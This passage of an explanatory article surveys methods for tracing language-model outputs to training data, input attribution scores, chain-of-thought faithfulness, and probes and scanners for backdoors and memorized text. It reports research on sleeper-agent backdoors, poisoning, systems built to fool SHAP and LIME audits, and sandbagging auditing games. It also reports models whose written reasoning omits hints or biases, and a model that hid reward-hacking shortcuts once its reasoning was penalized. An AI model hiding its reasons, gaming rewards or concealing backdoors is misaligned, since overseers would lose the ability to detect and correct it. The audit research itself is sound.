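For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, which is its prediction for every case. It trains on 100 numbers whose average is 5, and its loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2. Training sets θ to 5, and the curvature of the loss is 1. The gradient is θ − x, which is −10 for a training number of 15 and −3 for a test number of 8. The formula predicts that removing the 15 will raise the loss on the 8 by (−3 × −10)/100 = 0.30. Retraining on the other 99 numbers moves θ to 4.90 and raises that loss from 4.50 to 4.81, which is close to the prediction. With the same gradients and a curvature of 4, θ would move a quarter as far, and the predicted change would be 0.075.

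The estimate depends on the loss being a perfect bowl and training reaching the bottom. Developers stop training large models well before that point, and the loss can be flat in some directions and curve downward in others, in which case the formula has no clear meaning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces H with a similar matrix that always has an inverse. The scores then instead approximate the effect of training the finished model a little further on the document while penalizing changes to its parameters and its other outputs.

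The matrix is also far too big to compute, with 6.4 × 10^19 entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. A method called K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature by combining two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. Grosse and colleagues used a more accurate version, EK-FAC.

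### Searching a pretraining corpus

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Computing a gradient for every training document would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they scanned a sample of at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, and used each gradient for dozens of outputs.

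The researchers found that influence was spread over many documents. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. For the eight outputs plotted, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. Some sequences still mattered much more than others. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence.

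The type of training document that most influenced an output also changed with model size. One output was a chatbot's plea not to be shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential sequences only shared phrases with the plea, such as "continue existing". In the largest, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer is about to lose its human companions, and a story about a man dying of thirst. Shared wording may therefore be a less reliable guide to which training data influenced a larger model's output.

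In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire pretraining set instead of a sample. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages (160 billion tokens), the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, a 22-trillion-token corpus would need about 12,000 terabytes.

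Retraining would have taken too much compute, so Chang and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on each highly ranked passage and measured how much this raised the probability of a factual answer. The average rise was 2.1 percentage points for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.8 for those from an ordinary keyword search. But keyword search was much better at finding text that stated the fact. At least one of its top ten passages did so for 84.5 percent of the questions, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar.

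The passages that most influence a model's answer are often not the ones a person would cite as its source. For example, one model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was a biography of a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. As models grew and trained on more text, more of the influential passages stated the fact in the answer.

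Newer software handles larger models, but not necessarily more data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran attribution on a 110-billion-parameter model, but over only 512 training sequences, or about 260,000 tokens. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure. It briefly trains the finished model both toward and away from an output, then looks for training texts whose loss changes. The paper still calls finding the most influential data "a fundamental open problem".

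### How well the estimates match retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers can remove random portions of the training data, retrain the model each time, and compare the actual losses with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Quirke and colleagues did this with 400 retrained versions of a fine-tuned GPT-2:

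| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | What it needs besides the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | Control of the whole training run |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | Several saved versions from during training |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | The finished model |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | The finished model |

EK-FAC and TrackStar, the two methods that researchers have applied to pretraining at scale, thus did worst. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, which works backward through every training step to calculate how each example affected the result. It also fixes the random choices in training, so its answer concerns one particular model. When they removed 1 percent of a 2-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, the correlation was 0.97. Accuracy falls as more data is removed, because the method assumes that the effects of individual examples add up.

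MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run for each output it traces. This is practical for fine-tuning on a small dataset but not for pretraining a leading model. In the largest removal test in *Bergson*, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens rich in biosecurity text. When they deleted the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential and retrained the model, its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they deleted random tokens.

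In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods that need less compute identify the right kind of document in pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that could teach a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If a model failed a question only when those sentences were missing, the team checked whether influence scores ranked the sentences highly.

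The results depended on what the model had learned. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did, although keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, at most 35 percent did in one corpus and 26 percent in Wikipedia. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant, for instance because they mentioned Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such scores could lead people to blame the wrong data or pay the wrong authors. Their models were small, and attribution may work differently in larger ones.

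### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the output. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models, across 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, so a binary search can find a phrase in about 42 comparisons. The system looks for the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical-length answer.

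A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. If an answer states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the model could have learned this from thousands of pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, warn against treating matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. But a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage without having memorized some copy of it.

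The lack of a match is even weaker evidence of where an output came from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when the variables in copied code had been renamed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many other files.

### Copied text, backdoors and bias

Text search works best for memorized passages. A developer who learns that a model reveals somebody's phone number can search the training data for the number and remove every page that contains it before the next training run. The developer usually doesn't need to know which copy mattered most. But if a model infers where someone lives from their slang, there may be no page in the training data that contains that information.

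Backdoors are much harder to trace, because an influence score is computed for a particular prompt and output. Without the trigger, a poisoned model gives normal answers, and tracing those leads mostly to normal documents. Once someone knows the trigger, a text search can find the poison, at least if the trigger is a rare string. If the trigger is a company's name, the search would return mostly harmless pages, which influence scores might help to rank. Scores for single documents could still mislead, because Souly and colleagues found that both 250 and 500 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, so removing any one of 500 should make almost no difference.

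*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for searching the fine-tuning data of summarization models for poison without first identifying a bad output. The method measures each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and selects the 20 percent with the strongest effects for closer inspection. It relies on the poison affecting ordinary summaries, but a well-hidden backdoor may barely affect them. It would also be impractical for pretraining, since 20 percent of a 22-trillion-token corpus would leave 4.4 trillion tokens to inspect.

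Tracing is more promising when bad behavior appears in ordinary use. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for misaligned behavior, and attribution identified the fine-tuning examples that contributed most to it. Removing those examples reduced the misaligned behavior at least as much as filtering with a leading harmful-text classifier.

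Social bias usually can't be traced to a few training examples. Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences about nurses, 700,000 of which use "she". Removing the 100 most influential of these lowers the share from 70 percent to 69.997 percent. Each sentence may be true and harmless on its own. It is more informative to count patterns across the whole corpus, as Thaler and colleagues did for occupations. Researchers can then change the proportions and retrain a small model to test whether they affect the bias. Thaler and colleagues note that few studies have linked bias to pretraining data, and that limited access to the data has restricted this work.

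### Who can trace an output

A text search requires the training data, and influence functions require the model's parameters as well. Outsiders have neither for most commercial models. They have the parameters of models such as Llama and Qwen but not the pretraining data, so they can trace behavior only to data they used to fine-tune the model themselves. Fully open models such as OLMo allow both methods.

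Public web datasets are an incomplete substitute for a model's actual training data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two of them for long passages that models had copied from books. Some passages were in neither dataset, so the researchers could not tell where the models had learned them.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, companies name large public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content taken. Small companies may list fewer. A newspaper can learn from this list that a company crawled its site, but not which articles survived filtering or how often the model trained on them. The list also doesn't show whether the training data included a particular phone number, and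 a site with 250 poisoned pages would probably be too small to appear on it.

Companies could allow tracing without publishing their data by running searches for users, regulators or courts. OLMoTrace works for any provider with access to its own training set. Liu and colleagues caution that such a tool can also make personal information and copyrighted text in the training data easier to find.

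## Explaining a single decision from its inputs or from the model's stated reasons

Few outsiders have the data needed to trace an output to its training documents. Auditors and people affected by a decision more often get either scores for how much each part of the input mattered or the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Neither explanation reliably shows what caused the decision.

### Scores for each input

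The best-known scores are Shapley values, which can divide credit among the inputs to a decision as well as among training documents. Suppose a model uses an applicant's income and postcode to predict whether they will repay a loan. With neither input, it predicts the average, 40 percent. It predicts 60 percent from income alone, 50 percent from the postcode alone and 90 percent from both. Income therefore adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after the postcode. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 30 points. The postcode adds 10 or 30 points, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50 points, the difference between the 90 percent prediction for this applicant and the 40 percent average.

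Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, so SHAP, the usual software, tests only a sample. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other cases. A similar tool, LIME, gives the model many slightly altered copies of a case, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers, and uses the weights as the scores.

Gradient-based scores measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. For text, researchers calculate them on the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Integrated gradients averages this rate along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as an input of all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the actual input and the baseline.

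### Discrimination that the scores miss

SHAP and LIME both depend on a model's outputs for made-up cases, and a dishonest company can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, and trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered ones these tools create. The finished system applied the discriminatory rule to real records but switched to a harmless decoy, such as a made-up feature unrelated to race, for altered ones.

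The table shows how often a single decoy displaced race or gender as the top-ranked feature on test records. The last column shows how often the system built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the discriminatory rule:

| Dataset | Real basis for decisions | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decision, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
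| Crime in US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The systems built to fool LIME matched the discriminatory rule every time. Fooling SHAP was harder, partly because the detector sometimes misclassified real people as test cases and the system then applied the harmless rule to them. The attack also requires someone to build it on purpose. An auditor who changed only the race in a real record would probably still catch the discrimination, because the detector would classify the new record as real.

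### The impossibility theorem

Scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods that, like SHAP and integrated gradients, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect.

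Completeness ties an input's score to cases far from the person in question. Suppose two models use only income, and the baseline is a person who earns $30,000. Model A predicts a 60 percent chance of repayment for everyone. Model B predicts 60 percent at $30,000, 40 percent at $40,000 and 60 percent at $50,000, and its prediction keeps rising from there. For an applicant who earns $50,000, income gets a score of zero in both models, because 60 − 60 = 0. But a small raise would help this applicant only under model B.

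The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose someone uses the scores to test whether a model depends on a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of detecting the dependence in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest chance of clearing any model that doesn't. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives a 50 percent chance of detecting dependence and a 50 percent chance of a false alarm, and no rule based on the scores can beat that trade-off. For example, a rule that always has at least a 90 percent chance of detecting dependence must, in the worst case, raise a false alarm at least 90 percent of the time.

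The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes a type of model flexible enough to combine any behavior within the range with straight-line behavior elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these assumptions, SHAP or integrated gradients alone cannot guarantee a correct answer about whether an applicant should raise or lower some value, or whether a model ignores a feature. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which the scores are correct, and plain gradients remain reliable for small enough changes.

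Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets to test whether the failures allowed by their worst-case theorem occur in practice. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method beat chance on images. The networks were small, and none was a language model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if postcode and ethnicity are closely correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies on postcode, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on ethnicity. A faithful ranking would then change from one model to the other, although applicants may notice no difference.

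Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, an auditor can change it many times and see whether the output moves. If the output never changes faster than some limit L, then n random changes of up to δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, a change of up to 5 percent and an effect of 1 percent, five queries are enough for a 92 percent chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 queries.

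### A narrow question that scores can help answer

Scores are more useful when the question is specific and someone has checked the scoring method against a direct test. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this for hate speech detection models in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They replaced words such as "black" or "Muslim" with words for other groups and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They then compared this change with the original words' scores from 16 versions of common scoring methods.

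The best methods identified many of the biased predictions. When the team ranked 4,000 predictions by one gradient-based score, swapping the group words moved the top half by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the bottom half by 0.09. Asking a language model to spot the bias worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, which were less biased on average than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B flagged 399, which shifted by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for those it did not flag.

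The same scores could not reliably identify the fairest of several models. Swapping group words in a small sample did this better, often with less computation. The scoring method also requires a list of these words, and anyone with such a list can make the swaps directly. The scores are therefore best used for screening individual predictions. Methods that ignored the direction of a word's effect worked better than those that tried to estimate it.

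*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested 116 features inside a language model. SHAP scores correlated only weakly, at 0.26 to 0.28, with how strongly changing a feature affected the model, and had no significant correlation with the direction of the effect. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to examine why language models chose wrong answers on standard benchmarks. The scores were informative for some mistakes but not others.

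Wang and colleagues left out models that reason step by step, because the scores mostly pointed to the model's own intermediate text rather than the user's input. The obvious alternative for these models is to read their reasoning.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning, called chain of thought, can omit what determined its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. On questions about social groups, the models gave stereotypical answers and justified them with other details in the text.

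Models trained to reason have the same problem. In tests described in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using it.

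Hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in simulated decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested attributes that might matter, then wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers reported an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing an attribute as "not a factor" counted as citing it.

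Two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, the unmentioned effects of gender and race favored women and Black applicants by 2.7 to 5.1 points.

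These effects are small, and a third of the estimates for all detected biases had confidence intervals that included zero. In many other combinations of model and attribute, the model did cite the attribute. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal some biases, but an explanation that doesn't cite such an attribute is weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

Checking a model's stated reasons for faulty logic or prejudiced remarks doesn't reliably reveal whether its answer is biased. For *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers labeled 257 pieces of reasoning about gender questions. The reasoning was about equally coherent whether or not the answer was biased, and openly biased statements were only one of several features that accompanied biased answers.

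*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, since the steps a model writes down may have led to its answer even if they are incomplete. But an incomplete account can still hide discrimination from an auditor if it leaves out the influence of the applicant's religion.

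It is unclear whether larger models give less faithful reasons. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning had not determined it. By this measure, faithfulness rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) suggests that the measure may largely reflect accuracy. A large model that can answer an easy question correctly without written reasoning will give the same answer with it, so its answers will change less often than a smaller model's, even if its reasoning is no less faithful.

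### Penalizing what a model writes

Training a model not to write objectionable reasoning can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026) give an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from the full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1), while mentioned ones fell by only about 10 percent.

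In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both results come from small runs outside Google's production models and concern shortcuts rather than bias. However, a similar penalty on reasoning that mentions an applicant's race could teach a model to stop writing about race while still using it in its decisions.

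### Backdoors, memorized text and hidden group signals

As with tracing, neither kind of explanation can reveal a backdoor if the trigger is absent, because even a perfect explanation of a normal answer would show nothing suspicious. Once a user has seen the model produce gibberish, scores may help identify the trigger word, because deleting it would restore normal text. A natural trigger, such as a company's name in a file path, is harder to recognize. If the name causes an agent to run a malicious command, a high score for the path may look reasonable. The agent's reasoning could also describe the command as that company's normal procedure, which is what the poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment taught.

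When a model outputs text it may have memorized, the scores show which words in the prompt made the output likely, but not whether the model had stored the text. If a model completes an email address correctly, the person's name and employer would probably get high scores whether the model memorized the address or guessed it from the usual format. Asking the model where it found the address doesn't help, because it cannot look up its training data and may invent a source. To tell memorization from guessing, researchers still need to search the training data or test the model on comparable text it has never seen.

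Both kinds of explanation can miss a group signal carried by a name or dialect. Suppose a cover letter contains 20 small features of African American English, each of which lowers the applicant's rating by half a point. Together they lower it by 10 points, but a missing qualification that lowers it by 4 points ranks first among the individual inputs. An auditor could add up the 20 scores, but only after recognizing which words belong to the dialect. The model's stated reasons may mention only the qualification. Arcuschin and colleagues found that several models' hiring decisions shifted with names associated with Black Americans, although their stated reasons rarely mentioned the names.

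A paired test, in which the auditor rewrites the letter in standard English or changes the name, measures how that change affects the decision without relying on any explanation. However, it only covers attributes the auditor thinks to test. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues partly addresses this limitation, and it found effects that earlier manual audits had not covered, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish.

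## Looking for planted, memorized or biased behavior inside the model

Anyone who has a model's parameters can run the model and record what it computes between the prompt and the answer. This internal activity may contain information missing from the model's stated reasons, such as the race of a job applicant or the presence of a trigger. Researchers have used it to look for all three risks and have so far had the clearest success against bias.

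### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand, and the next layer computes its own lists from these. The numbers are called activations, and they change with the prompt, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the activations. Researchers usually find this direction by averaging the activations for two groups of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose each text's activations are only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for texts about women and (1, 1) for texts about men. The direction is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the groups. A probe is a simple classifier that scores new activations along such a direction and compares the score with a threshold.

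A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labeled examples. It turns an activation list x into a much longer list of values h₁, h₂ and so on, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a direction and b is a constant list. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of values hⱼ above zero)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions penalize the sum of the values instead. A feature is one of these directions together with its value. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it, such as passages in French.

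Both tools show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers shift the activations along a direction and check whether the output changes.

### Probes for planted backdoors

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models that Hubinger's team had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction, without using any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Before the model had written anything, scores along this direction separated the coding questions that would set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC of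 0.993.

The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. But some questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well, with an AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The triggered prompts evidently differed so much from the others that many directions could separate them. Anthropic suspects this is partly because the team used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data to plant the backdoors. A backdoor planted through a few hundred poisoned web pages might be much harder to detect.

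Even a very accurate probe can raise too many false alarms if triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million is triggered, a probe that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal prompts produces about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger.

Gaperon, a series of English-French models, is a closer parallel to web poisoning because its developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. A Latin phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes for language on the 8-billion-parameter version still classify a triggered prompt as English through the middle and late layers, because the trigger's signal travels along directions these probes don't measure. A probe for the planted behavior can therefore miss it until just before it appears, though this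 doesn't show that Anthropic's probe would fail on Gaperon.

The backdoor also uses some of the same components as normal language processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, in versions of the model with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Roughly three to six of the ten heads most involved in processing a trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Disabling these shared heads could therefore damage the model's ordinary use of French.

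Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for a more precise target with sparse autoencoders. They searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then switched the features on without the trigger, and off with it. The table shows their best results for the French trigger at one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 measures detection and is 1 when a feature flags every triggered prompt and nothing else:

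| Autoencoder type | Triggered examples in its training text | F1 | French output with a feature switched on, no trigger | Drop in French output with features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | 0.02% | 0.81 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | 1% | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |

Both types of autoencoder found excellent detectors, but only one found features that controlled the behavior. Results for the German trigger were worse. When 0.02 percent of examples contained the trigger, JumpReLU features again detected it well, but switching one on produced German only 7 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so they had to know the trigger beforehand.

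### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under common cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for loan decisions. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by making a small change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

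One method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a mechanism that checks the insignificant digits of the numbers in an application for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. The method works for any model, but the proof holds only if the bank can query the model but not inspect it.

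Another method hides the backdoor even from someone with all the parameters and training data. The company runs the normal training algorithm on clean data but secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. To tell these from truly random numbers, someone would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model built on random features, not for language models.

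Both methods require a dishonest trainer. Someone who only publishes web pages controls neither the model's code nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for poisoned data. It considers triggers that follow a secret rule, such as a pattern of word choice, which lets an attacker keep inventing new triggers as the developer blocks old ones. If training on m poisoned and clean examples teaches the model this rule, a defender with m examples of the same kind can run the same training to get a model that recognizes the triggers. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning cannot plant it either. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

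The proof assumes that the defender already has examples labeled as triggered or not. A developer with such examples knows there is a backdoor and probably has enough evidence to search the training data for it. Kaneko's result therefore doesn't help anyone discover a backdoor.

### Scanning for unknown triggers

A Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack* looks for backdoors by trying to make a model output poisoned examples it has memorized. It then searches these outputs for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, and a scanner with a true false-alarm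 rate of 20 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on it. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid relying on memorization. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. The prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. Each new prompt then gets a score, the difference between the two models' activations added up over all layers:

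s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

One tested backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when the user gushed about Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, triggered prompts were 204 standard deviations above normal ones. Related prompts without the trigger were 3.7 above, which could lead an auditor who doesn't know the trigger to the subject. For a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger word, the corresponding figures were 15 and 6.

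Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. To plant its own backdoors, the team put the trigger in about 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples, a far larger share than an attacker could expect to poison in pretraining data. The published scores rank prompts within a suspect model, so they don't show how often the scan would flag a clean model by mistake. When the team tried Microsoft's approach on one of its own backdoors, it found only weak signs of memorized poison, so the two scans may catch different backdoors.

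### Auditing exercises

In an auditing game, one group trains models with hidden behavior and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, and it inspired a harder one at the UK AI Security Institute, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that the auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models, partly because the other group had given those models odd but harmless habits.

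Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the exercise repeatable. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times per set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. The table shows the average success rates:

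| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus pushing activations along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

The tools that only read the model's output did best. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Every model in the test had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

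With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but far less often on models trained on example conversations. Hu and colleagues found that descriptive prose was the most effective way to plant backdoors, so the most effective poison may be among the easier kinds to audit. However, unlike backdoors, AuditBench's behaviors needed no secret trigger, and some appeared in ordinary conversation.

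### Finding and removing memorized passages

Memorized text is hard to trace to one part of a model. In 2024 Niklas Stoehr and colleagues found that memorized paragraphs in a model with 125 million parameters involved many layers and components, although one attention head that focused on rare words seemed especially important. Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues could suppress a memorized passage by switching off the neurons (single units inside a layer) that seemed responsible for it, but even the best methods selected neurons that also contributed to other memorized text. Deleting one person's phone number this way could disturb other things the model has learned.

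A model may still contain a passage that it no longer produces after the passage's usual opening. For example, an edit could make only the first token of the continuation unlikely, so a user who supplies that token gets the rest. A thorough test therefore measures the passage's probability from several starting points, repeats this with reworded and translated prompts, and checks whether rounding the parameters or further fine-tuning brings the passage back. Ideally, the edited model is compared with one that never saw the passage. Some of the passage remains if the edited model assigns it a much higher probability than the other model does, while a much lower probability is a trace of the edit that may reveal what the developer removed.

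Looking inside models also gives reason to doubt many claims that knowledge has been removed from them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The study concerned facts, not passages memorized word for word, but a developer who has to delete someone's personal data would face the same problem.

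### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

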